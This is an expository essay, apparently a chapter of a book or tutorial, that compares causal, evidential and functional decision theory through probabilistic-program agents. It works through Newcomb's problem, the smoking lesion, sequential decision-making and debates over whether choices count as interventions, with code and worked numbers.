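Yudkowsky and Soares accept the values 8 and 3, and they do so without claiming that a choice can change the past. Their functional decision theory asks which output of the agent's decision procedure would have the best results. Yudkowsky, in *Timeless Decision Theory*, had proposed a related theory that represents the decision-maker as one of several correlated computations. A functional decision theorist intervenes on a variable that stands for the procedure's output, and two arrows lead out of it:

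output → action

output → prediction

The second arrow exists because the predictor has an accurate model of the procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly, they give the same answer to the same sum. It makes little sense to imagine one giving a different answer while the arithmetic stays the same.

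This gives a new reading of `computed` without changing its code. The function uses its argument twice, once for the payoff and once for the prediction. If the argument is a physical action, its use in the prediction corresponds to an arrow from the present to the past. If the argument is an algorithm's output, the two uses correspond to the two arrows above.

A causal theorist can reply that the agent is choosing an action, and that no arrow runs from the action to the prediction. On this view, `computed` makes the same kind of mistake as the program that bought hair dye, because it represents a correlation as an effect. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the physical action does not cause the prediction. One of their networks for Newcomb's problem has an arrow from the act to the agent's predisposition, but they warn that this arrow represents only a correlation, and they reverse it for their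 causal agent. The remaining dispute is whether a rational agent should suppose a different act or a different output.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, distinguishes the agent's own model from the true one, and defines a causal decision theorist as someone who maximises expected utility under intervention in their own model. For now, we can use that definition to classify an agent that runs `computed` and takes its argument to be the action as a causal decision theorist with a false belief about predictors.

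The functional reading needs information that neither the payoffs nor the joint distribution contains. The lesion problem has the same joint distribution as Newcomb's problem and, apart from the constant 10, the same utilities. But functional decision theory recommends smoking in the lesion problem, because a lesion doesn't model anyone's reasoning, and taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor does. A programmer would have to redraw the lesion in one program and compute the prediction in the other. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that there is no general method for discovering such dependences from observation and experiment, and describe this as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

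They argue that the two problems differ. Suppose a causal decision theorist could sign a binding agreement, before the predictor made its prediction, to take one box. She would sign, because signing would make the box more likely to be full. She would refuse a similar agreement not to smoke, because signing it would not affect whether she has the lesion.

The difference also shows up in what the agents earn. The causal program did best in the lesion problem. But if Newcomb's predictor remains right 80% of the time for each choice, the share of full boxes depends on what kind of agent is choosing:

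| Two-query agent, alpha = 1 | Average payoff the program computes | Average payoff it receives |
|---|---|---|
| `independent` | 5.73 | 4.34 |
| `computed` | 7.97 | 7.97 |

Causal theorists usually answer that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that each of them would have had another $1 by taking both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to the choice it expects, however the agent arrives at it. They contrast this with a predictor that rewards people for always picking the alphabetically first option, which would reward a particular method of deciding. This answers the charge of unfairness, but it doesn't show that average earnings are the right test, which causal theorists dispute.

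The functional reading and ordinary conditioning give different answers when the boxes are transparent. If the agent can see the $10 and the program conditions on that, `computed` gives 10 for one box and 11 for two, so the agent takes both. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* reports that evidential decision theory still prescribes one box, which would follow from conditioning on the action but not on what the agent sees. Functional decision theory supposes a different output for the input "full box", and the predictor's model then gives that output too. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore take only one box even when they can see that both are full.

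### Scoring a single payoff

All the values so far belong to two-query agents. A one-query agent draws the action and the prediction together, ties them with the condition from `tied`, and scores the payoff of that single run. By the one-query rule, which exponentiates before averaging, its weights at alpha = 1 are:

one box: 0.8 × e^10 + 0.2 × e^0 ≈ 17,621

two boxes: 0.2 × e^11 + 0.8 × e^1 ≈ 11,977

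This agent takes one box with probability 17,621/29,598 (about 0.60), compared with 0.993 for the two-query agent. Replacing the condition with the line from `computed` would change nothing, because the joint distribution is the same.

The agent takes two boxes with probability 0.40, the same as the probability of smoking in the program that shared one lesion. As in that program, scoring leaves almost only the lucky runs, which here are the runs with a full box, and the agent prefers two boxes once alpha exceeds ln 4 (about 1.39).

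At high alpha, the agent takes both boxes, as a causal decision theorist would, but for a different reason. It chooses the action that is the best evidence for the best possible outcome, which here is $11, the largest payoff in the table.

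## What happens when the agent acts more than once?

An agent that acts several times has to consider its past and later actions as well as its present one. Its past actions might be evidence about hidden facts, and it has to predict its later actions to work out what the present one is worth. A programmer can choose causal or evidential reasoning separately for past and later actions, so the same agent could use both.

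### The recursive agent

The book by Evans and colleagues, in StampyAI's copy, introduces repeated choice with an agent on a line of integers. It starts at 0 and acts four times, each time moving one place left or right or staying put. It earns 1 if it acts from position 3 and nothing elsewhere, so it has to go right three times in a row. Slightly shortened, the agent is:

```
var act = function(state, timeLeft) {
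  return Infer({ model() {
    var action = uniformDraw([-1, 0, 1]);
    factor(alpha * expectedUtility(state, action, timeLeft));
    return action;
  }});
};

var expectedUtility = function(state, action, timeLeft) {
  var now = utility(state);
  return timeLeft === 1 ? now : now + expectation(Infer({ model() {
    var next = transition(state, action);
    var nextAction = sample(act(next, timeLeft - 1));
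    return expectedUtility(next, nextAction, timeLeft - 1);
  }}));
};
```

The function `act` is the choice query, and the `Infer` inside `expectedUtility` is the outcome query. The outcome query draws the next state, then calls `act` to sample what the agent itself would do there with one action fewer left. It passes both to `expectedUtility`, which repeats the process until time runs out. In symbols:

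EU(s, a) = U(s, a) + E[EU(s′, a′)]

Here s′ comes from the world model and a′ from the agent's own choice probabilities. Each outcome query averages over chance events before any scoring starts, so the agent isn't optimistic about them.

The agent predicts its own mistakes as well as its plans. At alpha = 100, the book's setting, it practically always moves right. At alpha = 1, an agent at position 2 with two actions remaining moves right with probability e/(e + 2), or about 0.58. Moving right from position 1 is therefore worth only 0.58, and the agent does so with probability 0.47. At the start, moving right is worth 0.58 × 0.47 = 0.27, and the agent does so with probability 0.40, not much higher than the one-in-three chance if it moved at random. If the agent assumed it would make the later moves perfectly, it would move right at the start with probability 0.58.

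### Past actions and hidden facts

Some of the book's agents don't know the full state of the world. They keep a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible states, and revise it after each observation. With the names shortened, the update is:

```
var updateBelief = function(belief, observation, action) {
  return Infer({ model() {
    var state = sample(belief);
    var next = transition(state, action);
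    condition(look(next) === observation);
    return next;
  }});
};
```

The action appears only as an argument to `transition`, and the only condition is about the observation. The book also gives the update as a formula, which is standard for problems of this kind. Hahsler, in *update_belief*, a documentation page for an R package, has the same one:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s), summed over the old states s

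T is the probability of moving to a state, and O is the probability of an observation. No term gives the probability that the agent would take action a in state s, so the agent doesn't treat its past actions as evidence. Suppose an agent thinks a slot machine is equally likely to have a payout rate of 60% or 40%. A payout raises the probability it assigns to the 60% rate from 0.5 to 0.6, but its decision to pull the lever doesn't change that probability.

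A programmer could make actions count as evidence by adding one line after the state is sampled:

```
condition(habit(state) === action);
```

With the numbers from the smoking lesion problem, an agent that had just smoked would then assign probability 0.8 to having the lesion. The standard update leaves this probability at 0.5.

Which update is right depends on how the action came about. If the agent chose using only its belief and some independent noise, the hidden state could affect the choice only through observations that the belief already includes, so the extra line would add evidence that doesn't exist. But if the lesion pushed the agent towards smoking in a way it couldn't notice, its past smoking is evidence of the lesion, and the standard update ignores it.

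### The present action and later ones

When the recursive agent predicts its next action, it gives `act` the next state and the time left, plus the updated belief in problems with hidden facts. It doesn't pass along the action it is considering, so today's action can affect tomorrow's only by changing the world or what the agent learns. The agent has nothing to learn about its own character, because the program gives the agent its exact utilities and alpha. It therefore can't reason as a smoker may, that if she smokes today, she is probably the kind of person who will smoke tomorrow.

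The book also describes agents that predict their own choices badly. Suppose a reward t days away is worth 1/(1 + 2t) of its face value. Then $110 in 31 days is worth $1.75 now and $100 in 30 days is worth $1.64, so the agent prefers to wait for the $110. On day 30, the $100 is worth $100 and the $110 is worth only $36.67, so the agent takes the $100. The book's "naive" agent assumes that its later self will share its present preference, so it wrongly expects to wait. A sophisticated agent predicts the change of mind and might pay a little now to prevent it. Both agents can use the same recursive program, with different assumptions about how the later self discounts rewards.

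### One causal theory and two evidential ones

Everitt, Leike and Hutter extend both decision theories to repeated choice in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*. A hidden state can influence everything the agent does and sees. After each action the agent receives a percept, which is an observation that carries some utility. For a history h, an action a and a policy π that fixes all later actions, all three of their theories have the form:

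V(h, a) = Σ P(e | …) · (U(e) + V(h, a, e)), summed over the next percepts e

In the last term, π chooses the next action. The theories differ only in the probability of the next percept:

| Theory | Probability of the next percept |
|---|---|
| Causal | P(e \| h, do(a)) |
| Action-evidential | P(e \| h, a) |
| Policy-evidential | P(e \| h, a, and later actions follow π) |

Evidential theory splits into different versions when the agent acts more than once, because a later action can be evidence about the present. If a hidden parasite makes people fond of cats, someone's refusal to stroke a cat tomorrow is evidence that they are healthy today. An evidential theorist has to decide whether to take tomorrow's action into account today. A causal theorist doesn't face this choice, because intervening on tomorrow's action removes the causal link from the parasite to that action. The paper proves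 that intervening on the whole policy gives the same probabilities for the next percept as intervening on the next action alone.

The policy must also be one the agent would still follow when the time came. The paper illustrates this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look into the second box before choosing. The first box holds $1,000, the second may hold $1,000,000, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. The policy of looking and then taking one box whatever it sees has a policy-evidential value of $990,000. But an agent that had seen the million would take both boxes, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. Both kinds of evidential agent therefore refuse to look, even though looking is free. The causal agent is indifferent to looking, because it plans to take both boxes and values that at $501,000 whether or not it looks.

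### A doctor and a kitten

Another example in the paper adds a doctor's visit to its kitten-and-parasite version of the smoking lesion. As before, half of all people are infected, sickness lowers utility by 10 and petting the kitten raises it by 1. The agent can first see a doctor, which lowers utility by 4 and removes any parasite. An infected agent that skips the doctor falls sick at once with probability 0.8, and otherwise meets a kitten before falling sick. A healthy agent always meets a kitten.

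A notebook by Leike and Everitt computes the values of the three policies:

| Policy | Causal | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the doctor | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| No doctor, pet the kitten | −4.40 | −6.07 | −6.89 |
| No doctor, don't pet the kitten | −5 | −4.29 | −3.55 |

The causal value of skipping the doctor and then petting the kitten is −4.4. The chance of falling sick at once is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which lowers the expected value by 4 units. The agent meets a kitten with probability 0.6, and an agent that meets one has a 1/6 chance of being infected. Petting is then worth (1/6) × (−9) + (5/6) × 1 = −0.67 on average, which contributes 0.6 × (−0.67) = −0.4 to the total.

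The action-evidential agent uses petting as evidence only when it has a kitten in front of it. Only 1 in 21 people who meet a kitten and leave it alone are infected, so not petting is better for this agent. But it still gives itself a 0.4 probability of falling sick at once, so it sees the doctor. The policy-evidential agent counts its future restraint as evidence from the start. This lowers its probability of falling sick at once to 10/31, or about 0.32, so it skips the doctor. In the story this is a mistake, because people who skip the doctor and leave the kitten alone actually average −5.

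The paper explains that the policy-evidential agent reasons from the fact that it would not pet a kitten if it met one. However, the calculation also depends on a meaningless action that the notebook adds for agents that fall sick at once. These agents have nothing left to decide, but the formulas require two actions in every history. The added action has two equally likely values, and the policy specifies one of them, so conditioning on the policy discards half of the runs with immediate sickness for this reason alone. If the added action had only one possible value, the probability of falling sick at once would be 0.49, skipping the doctor would be worth −5.12, and the policy-evidential agent would see the doctor too.

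The paper's explanation fits a different calculation, which conditions on how a person is disposed to treat kittens, whether or not they meet one. Of the people disposed to leave kittens alone, a fifth are infected, so skipping the doctor would be worth 0.2 × (−10) = −2. An agent that reasoned this way would stay at home no matter how the programmer handled the meaningless action.

The recursive program gives the causal values, provided its world model draws the parasite independently of what the agent does. At alpha = 1 it assigns skipping the doctor a value of −4.56, a little below −4.40, because it predicts that it will leave the kitten alone about a quarter of the time. It sees the doctor with probability 0.64. As alpha grows, its values approach the causal column, and it always sees the doctor.

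### When a supposed action becomes evidence

The program and the causal definition don't always agree, though. Suppose smoking gives its pleasure at the first step, and any cancer appears only at the second, when the agent has no choices left. The recursive program draws the lesion with probability 0.5 regardless of the action, and its belief update doesn't depend on the action either. Smoking is worth 1 − 5 = −4 and abstaining is worth −5, as before.

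Under the paper's causal definition, the agent intervenes on smoking when it predicts the first percept. By the second step, smoking is part of the history, which the formula conditions on in the ordinary way. The probability of the lesion is then 0.8 after smoking and 0.2 after abstaining, which gives values of −7 and −2. The agent therefore abstains because smoking is evidence of the lesion, even though its definition is meant to be causal. The paper's own sequential examples don't show this because in each of them the first action is equally likely in every hidden state.

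The definition applies the same rule to actions the agent has taken and actions it is only considering. An action it has taken may be evidence about a hidden cause, and the paper explicitly allows all its agents, including the causal one, to use that evidence. But a causal agent shouldn't treat an action it is only considering as evidence just because the plan has moved to the next step. A repaired definition would keep treating every hypothetical action as an intervention until the end of the plan.

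The recursive program therefore matches the paper's causal definition if alpha is high and earlier actions carry no information about the hidden state. If earlier actions carry such information, the program is more strictly causal than the definition, but it also ignores anything the agent could have learned from its real past actions.

### Mistaking one's own guess for evidence

An agent that uses its past actions as evidence can draw false conclusions if those actions don't have the causes it assumes. Suppose a model learns from records of experts who look for a prize in one of two boxes and, thanks to inside information, pick the right box 90% of the time. The model doesn't have this information, so it predicts each box with probability 0.5 and picks one at random. If it then treats its own pick as an expert's, it assigns probability 0.9 to the prize being in that box, although the true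 probability is still 0.5. If the prize were worth 5, the model would pay 3 for the contents of its box and lose 0.5 on average.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) discusses errors of this kind in sequence models and calls them auto-suggestive delusions. A sequence model predicts each item from the items before it, and when the model acts, some of those items are its own outputs. To prevent these errors, the paper proposes treating the model's own actions as interventions, as the book's belief update already does.

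### Mispredicting one's own later choices

A different error concerns later actions. *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) studies agents that choose each action by conditioning on eventual success. In its example, a runner in a mountain race chooses between a ridge and a forest, and each path later forks. On the ridge, one branch leads to certain success and the other ends in a chasm. In the forest, both branches give success with probability 3/4.

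Suppose a program draws both turns at random, keeps the successful runs and returns the first turn. A random runner on the ridge succeeds half the time, so the program chooses the ridge with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.75) = 0.4. But if it reaches the fork on the ridge and conditions on success again, it never takes the branch to the chasm, so it would always succeed on the ridge. The program underestimates the chance of success on the ridge because it predicts its later choice from the random prior instead of from its own policy. Karwowski and Douglas call this incoherence. They use the race to prove that conditioning on success doesn't guarantee a coherent policy, however strictly the agent is assumed to follow its expected returns.

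One remedy is to retrain the program on its own behaviour, so that each round's policy becomes the next round's prior. In the race this gives:

| Policy | Probability of the ridge | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| After conditioning once | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| After two rounds | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| After three rounds | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| After ten rounds | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The first round removes the mistake at the fork, which raises the overall chance of success, but it also makes the runner less likely to take the ridge. The program accounts for its own improvement only in later rounds. Karwowski and Douglas prove that retraining never lowers the expected return, and that it leads to an optimal policy if the original prior gives every action some probability.

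Both results can fail when chance affects the outcome and success has probability proportional to exp(reward), as in Tom's choice of restaurant, so they need a restriction that the paper omits. After one round of conditioning, Tom chooses the Italian restaurant with probability 0.62, which lowers his average utility. Further rounds move that probability towards 1. Retraining corrects Tom's predictions of his own choices, but he remains too optimistic about the kitchen.

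The recursive agent doesn't have the runner's problem, because it samples its later choices from `act`, the same function it will use when it reaches the fork. If success is worth 1, an agent with a high alpha values the ridge at nearly 1 and takes it. At alpha = 1, though, it expects to pick the safe branch with probability only 0.73, so it slightly prefers the forest. It favours the ridge only when alpha exceeds ln 3, or about 1.1. Below that value, the forest is the better choice because the agent is too likely to take the wrong branch at the fork.

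## Is a freshly drawn action an intervention or a missing correlation?

Most of the agents so far begin a choice by drawing a candidate action from a source that nothing else in the program influences. People who agree on everything such a program outputs can still disagree about what this draw represents. On the causal reading, it represents an intervention. Deliberation sets the action from outside, so the action carries no information about its usual causes. On the evidential reading, the program only conditions, and it agrees with causal decision theory because the programmer left out the correlations that would have made the action informative.

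For Tom's dinner the two descriptions are interchangeable. Once a lesion or a predictor is involved, they recommend different code.

### Choosing as intervening

In 1994 Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, traced the disputes over Newcomb-like problems to a distinction between two events. An agent can condition on an event, such as smoking, or on an action to bring that event about. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, reconstructs their argument roughly as follows:

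1. A rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, using ordinary probabilities conditional on the option.
2. In a genuine choice, the options are interventions, meaning causes of the action that nothing else in the model influences.
3. Two variables are independent unless one causes the other, they share a cause, or the agent has conditioned on a common effect. This is the Causal Markov Condition, the main axiom of causal diagrams.
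4. So an option is independent of everything it doesn't affect, and its conditional expected utility is its causal value.

A small extension of the lesion program shows the distinction at work. Here `push` is an outside cause that can force either action or leave the habit alone:

```
var withPush = function(setting) {
  return Infer({ model() {
    var lesion = hasLesion();
    var push = uniformDraw(['smoke', 'abstain', 'none']);
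    var smoke = push === 'none' ? habit(lesion) : push === 'smoke';
    condition(push === setting);
    return utility(smoke, lesion);
  }});
};
```

Conditioning on the push gives the causal values, −4 for smoking and −5 for abstaining. If the programmer conditions on `smoke` instead, the habitual smokers are still included, the lesion has probability 0.6 among smokers and 0.4 among abstainers, and the values become −5 for smoking and −4 for abstaining. Neither version uses a `do` operator. Huber's *Intervening is Conditioning* defends the general thesis that probabilities after an intervention can be considered certain conditional probabilities. So a program isn't evidential just because it "only conditions". The standard agent has no `'none'` setting, so the push and the action are a single variable, and we can't tell from the code which of the two it represents.

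Many causal theorists would reject the opening premise. They think a rational agent should sometimes take the option it expects to leave it worse off, because taking one box is an ineffective way to get rich. Stern replies in *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* that the premise is close to a truism, and that anyone who rejects it needs a better explanation than causal theorists usually give. If the rest of the argument works, causal theorists don't need to reject the premise.

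### Choices that have causes

The claim that choices are interventions is harder to defend. *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which a disposition fully determines the agent's choice, and the predictor errs only because it detects the disposition imperfectly. The choice then has no outside cause, so no intervention is available. The agent still has a decision to make. Robots do too, and hardly anyone thinks their choices are free of causation. An agent program with a very high alpha is in this position, since anyone who has its code can work out what it will choose.

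Even where outside causes exist, they may not belong to the agent. Random electrical fluctuations in someone's muscles could make them take one box whatever their disposition. Such a twitch meets the technical definition of an intervention, but it would be strange to evaluate one-boxing by supposing a twitch. I think `uniformDraw` is uncomfortably similar to a twitch, because it produces a candidate without using the agent's utilities. The result becomes the agent's choice only through the scoring that follows.

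Defending the interventionist, Stern grants that someone facing Newcomb's predictor should be confident that they aren't intervening, because the predictor predicts everybody well. But then, Stern argues, they should also be confident that they aren't making a genuine choice, and the standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. They should therefore decide as if they were intervening. This reply defends the premise by making it part of the definition of "choice". A programmer who wants a robot to do well in the situation it is actually in has little reason to adopt that definition.

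*Decision Making via Graphical Models* attributes the problem to two perspectives on a choice. The person deciding sees the choice as outside the causes at work, while an observer can see what caused it, as when cold weather causes someone to put on a sweater. Nested queries can represent both perspectives at once. In the vending machine example, the outer query takes the observer's view, in which wanting a cookie causes Sally to press b, while the inner query models her own choice and treats the button as a fresh draw.

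Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, notes that Glymour and Meek's single rule gives causal advice to agents that represent themselves as intervening and evidential advice to agents that don't. Glymour and Meek left open which representation is right.

### When a fresh draw still carries information

The Causal Markov Condition is plausible for objective chances, but an agent's own probabilities can violate it. *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* has an example that takes three lines of code:

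```
var chance = uniformDraw([0.9, 0.1]);
var push = flip(chance);
var cancer = flip(chance);
```

The agent knows that the push and the cancer are causally unconnected, but not whether both have a chance of 0.9 or both have a chance of 0.1. Seeing the push makes 0.9 more likely, so the probability of cancer given the push is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, up from 0.5. `chance` is only a number the agent is unsure of, not a common cause in the world. An agent that conditions on the push would therefore be acting on a spurious correlation, even though the push is an intervention.

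Stern considers two repairs. "Chance transparency" requires that an agent making a genuine choice be certain of the chance of each of its options. "Chance indifference" requires those chances to be equal, on the grounds that a choice isn't fully yours if the chances already incline you one way. Either suffices here, because if an option has the same chance c under every hypothesis, c factors out of the sums and cancels, as the action prior did in the earlier proof that the two values agree. A uniform action prior meets both requirements, and a fixed uneven one meets only transparency.

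The other repair stops treating the agent's choice as evidence about which causal hypothesis is true. David Lewis and Brian Skyrms proposed evaluating each option under every causal hypothesis and weighting the results by the agent's prior probabilities. Cancer then has probability 0.5 whether or not the agent pushes. *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* argues that this makes interventions redundant. If "the box is full" and "the box is empty" are separate hypotheses, taking both boxes is better by the same amount under each, even for an agent that conditions on its action within each hypothesis. The program that redraws the lesion can be read the same way, because its outcome query weights the two possible states by their prior probabilities and needs no theory of free choice.

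Foreknowledge can also break the independence. Suppose an oracle reveals that your lungs will blacken, and smoking causes cancer only by blackening lungs. Hitchcock revisits Glymour and Meek's proposal in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*. His version supposes the intervention before conditioning on the oracle's news, so smoking adds nothing to the risk of cancer.

In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern discusses a harder case from Nevin Climenhaga. A burglar will pick one of 1,000 houses at random and break down its door. An infallible crystal ball shows your door lying on the ground tomorrow. You could kick it down yourself, but you would hurt your foot. Given the fallen door, the probability of burglary is 1/1,000 if you kick and close to 1 if you don't. An outcome query that takes `kick` as an argument and then conditions on the fallen door will therefore favour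 kicking, even though kicking doesn't affect which house the burglar picks.

Stern recommends setting the door to "down" by intervention instead of conditioning on it, which leaves the probability of burglary at 1/1,000 for both options. Stern's justification is that a genuine choice must be independent of anything the agent already has evidence about. Chance indifference helps motivate this. If the chance of kicking starts at 0.5 and only a kick or the burglar can bring down the door, conditioning on the fallen door raises that chance to 0.999, so the choice is nearly settled by the evidence. The drawback is that an agent that has decided not to kick should expect to be burgled, whatever probability of burglary it used in deciding. Stern is not troubled that some readers may find these constraints on choice too demanding, and says their complaint could become a new argument against causal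 decision theory.

### The case for a missing correlation

The evidential reading rests on an argument of its own:

1. The values the program computes are the expected utilities conditional on each action in the agent's own model.
2. A rational agent uses all its evidence about the outcome, including any correlation between its action and hidden facts.
3. The program draws the action independently, so its model contains no such correlation.
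4. If the world does contain one, the program gives causal advice only because its author left it out.

The redrawing program is the obvious counterexample to the opening step. Its choice query contains a correlation between smoking and the lesion that the outcome query doesn't use. An evidential theorist can answer that only the outcome query represents what the agent believes, and that the lesion in the choice query is part of the mechanism that produces its behaviour. That seems a fair reading, but the code doesn't require it.

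Causal theorists reject the next premise because they think a correlation without influence is irrelevant to what an agent should do. Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory in *The Logic of Decision*, treated actions as propositions with probabilities, so an agent needs no special way of supposing an action. He also thought that an agent acts on the beliefs and desires it has at the end of deliberation, when the action should no longer be evidence about anything else. Stern notes that Jeffrey was later among those who doubted that Newcomb's problem involves a genuine choice. So on Jeffrey's view, a real decision leaves no correlation for an intervention to remove.

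Arif Ahmed objects using cases in which the agent knows that its action has causes. In one, an agent in a deterministic world chooses between two bets on P, the proposition that the past was such as to cause the agent to take the second bet.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | 10 | −1 |
| Second bet | 1 | −10 |

A program that draws P independently of the action values the first bet at 9 more than the second, however probable P is. But taking the first bet makes it certain that P is false, so anyone who takes it loses 1, while anyone who takes the second wins 1. Causal theorists can reply that a person who took the first bet would have lost 10 on the second. This reply is consistent, but to accept it the agent must take seriously a combination of past and action that it knows to be impossible.

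The last step assumes that there was a correlation to leave out. The tickle defence denies this for agents that know themselves well enough.

### Knowing one's own desires

In its simple form, the tickle defence relies on a craving that the agent can feel. The philosopher Ellery Eells generalised it, and Huttegger (2023) sets out the reasoning in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. A hidden cause can influence a rational agent's action only through the agent's beliefs and desires, which the agent knows. Given that knowledge, the action gives the agent no further evidence about the hidden cause, so the action's evidential and causal values coincide.

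An agent program has this self-knowledge from the start. The claim about how the lesion influences the choice is less secure, because in a softmax agent the lesion can act through the action prior and shift the choice without changing any belief or desire. The agent's action would then be evidence of the lesion even if the agent knew its utilities perfectly.

David Lewis made a related objection about people. He granted that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge never faces a Newcomb problem, but thought decision theory should also apply to partly rational people, who may not know how strong their own desires are. Huttegger answers that we should compare the best versions of the two theories, and that causal decision theory is also demanding to use. Stern's harder case is a predictor that responds both to the agent's inclination and to whether the agent follows through, so knowing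 the inclination leaves some of the correlation in place.

### Deliberation that gets stuck

Skyrms objected that deliberation may never reach the state of self-knowledge that the defence describes. To illustrate his argument with Newcomb's problem, let t be the agent's probability that it will take both boxes, and let g be the probability that the opaque box is full given one-boxing minus the probability that it is full given two-boxing. If a full opaque box holds $10 and the other box holds $1, two-boxing has the higher evidential value only when g is below 0.1. With an 80% predictor, g starts at 0.6.

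Skyrms assumed that t rises when two boxes look better and falls when one box does, and that g shrinks smoothly to zero as the agent becomes certain of either action. Suppose that g = 2.4 · t(1 − t), which is 0.6 at even odds. An agent that starts there moves towards one box until t falls to about 0.04. At that point g is 0.1, so the options tie and deliberation stops. A slightly lower t would make two boxes look better and push the agent back. The agent therefore ends up about 96% sure of taking one box, although causal decision theory forbids it. Only an agent that starts with t above about 0.96 goes on to two boxes.

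Huttegger rejects the assumption that g depends on how certain the agent is about its action. The correlation is supposed to fade because the agent learns about its own attitudes, and that learning needn't stop when two options tie. Huttegger therefore lets the two conditional probabilities move towards each other for as long as they differ. If each round of reflection halved g, it would go from 0.6 to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.075. The agent might lean towards taking one box at first, but from the third halving onwards taking two would look better, and the agent would start to lean that way instead.

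This answers Skyrms if reflection keeps producing information. Huttegger accepts that it may not, for example when the agent believes the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent can find out. The reconciliation covers agents that act with "integrity", choosing only from their beliefs, utilities and a decision rule they endorse.

The standard two-query agent doesn't reflect this way, since it computes its values only once. But on this account, both Newcomb programs are useful. `tied`, which keeps the gap at 0.6, describes an agent at the start of deliberation. `independent` describes one that has finished, and its missing correlation isn't a mistake if the agent has integrity.

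### Probabilities for one's own actions

Skyrms's dynamics require an agent to have probabilities for the actions it is choosing among. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi held that an agent should have no such probabilities. Stern quotes Levi's slogan for this view, "deliberation crowds out prediction". One argument for it is that we can usually measure how probable someone thinks an event is by the odds at which they would bet on it, but this fails for their own choices. If Tom could bet on where he will eat tonight, he could go there and collect, so his odds would reflect his plans rather than his expectations. Such a probability also wouldn't help him choose, since he should go to the better restaurant however likely he thinks he is to go there.

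The thesis is awkward for evidential decision theory in its usual form, because P(o | a) is a ratio with P(a) in the denominator, but it causes no trouble for an outcome query that takes the action as an argument. Alan Hájek is among the opponents of the thesis, and Huttegger sides with them as a working assumption. People who know they sometimes fail to do what is best seem to have a use for predictions about themselves, and the recursive agent relies on such predictions. But the agent's predictions concern its later actions, so a supporter of the thesis can accept them while rejecting probabilities for the present choice.

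The action prior can't be the agent's prediction of its own choice, at least in Tom's case, because it gives each restaurant probability 0.5, while the finished program goes to the French one with probability 0.89. On Spohn and Levi's view, the prior has to be part of the mechanism that generates noisy behaviour. The version of the agent that uses `argMax` shows that an agent doesn't need an action prior.

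A uniform prior over actions doesn't affect the agent's choice, because it cancels out. Any other prior shifts the probabilities of a noisy choice, as Sally's bias towards a single press did. If Tom drew "italian" nine times in ten, he would eat French with probability 0.48 at alpha = 1, but still almost always at alpha = 5. When the agent always takes the best action, the prior makes no difference unless it gives that action zero probability or two actions tie for best.

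Uniformity also depends on how the programmer lists the options. If the program lists the Italian restaurant's window table and bar table as separate options, Tom's chance of eating French falls from 0.89 to 0.80, even though his preferences haven't changed. Chance indifference, as a principle about choice, has the same weakness, because giving every option an equal chance requires first deciding what counts as one option.

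### Where the readings call for different code

Both sides agree on any given program's joint distribution, expected utilities and choice probabilities, and on what would happen if someone replaced the line that draws the action with a fixed value. They give different advice to a programmer who has a situation in mind but hasn't yet written the model.

| The situation | Causal reading | Evidential reading |
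|---|---|---|
| Nothing else influences the action | Draw the action afresh | Draw the action afresh |
| A lesion works only through a craving the agent feels | Condition on the craving, then pass the action as an argument | Condition on the craving; conditioning on the action as well changes nothing |
| A lesion pushes the agent without its noticing | Redraw the lesion in the outcome query | Generate the habit from the lesion and condition on the action |
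| A predictor knows more about the agent than it knows about itself | Use `independent` | Use `tied` |

In the craving case, the two programs differ in form but choose the same action. The two programs for the unnoticed push are the redrawing program and the conditioning program, and they favour opposite actions.

Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, tries to remove the remaining disagreement by changing what counts as a cause. He holds that causal beliefs, by the very meaning of causation, constrain the conditional probabilities an evidential theorist uses. In realistic cases, he expects both theories to give the causal theorist's recommendation. In the most supernatural versions of Newcomb's problem, he recommends taking one box and concludes that causation there is strange. A programmer who agreed could write `computed` for such a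 predictor and call the arrow from action to prediction causal. Price expects the objection that his proposal merely relabels the theories.

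## Do people choose as the standard program does?

The textbook that Tom comes from uses its agents mainly to infer people's preferences from their actions, so it matters whether people choose as the standard two-query agent does. That agent follows causal decision theory by default. A researcher who uses it to infer the preferences of someone who reasons evidentially can get them badly wrong.

### An observer around the agent

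An observer query runs an agent's program inside a larger one and keeps the runs in which the agent does what the real person did. Suppose someone facing the lesion problem abstains, and we want to know whether they like smoking (worth +1 to them) or dislike it (−1):

```
var observer = function(agent) {
  return Infer({ model() {
    var taste = uniformDraw([1, -1]);
    var smoke = sample(agent(taste));
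    condition(smoke === false);
    return taste;
  }});
};
```

Here `agent` is one of the two-query lesion programs, with `taste` as the utility of smoking. The observer draws a taste, lets an agent with that taste choose, and discards the runs in which the agent smokes.

The action is evidence for the observer even if the agent inside reasons causally. This is consistent because the agent and the observer run different queries. The agent's outcome query computes what would follow from each action, and it finishes before the observer's condition applies. The observer infers what led to the action that the person actually took. Taste is one of the causes, so the action is evidence about taste. A causal decision theorist can therefore learn from a neighbour's choices, or from their own after making them.

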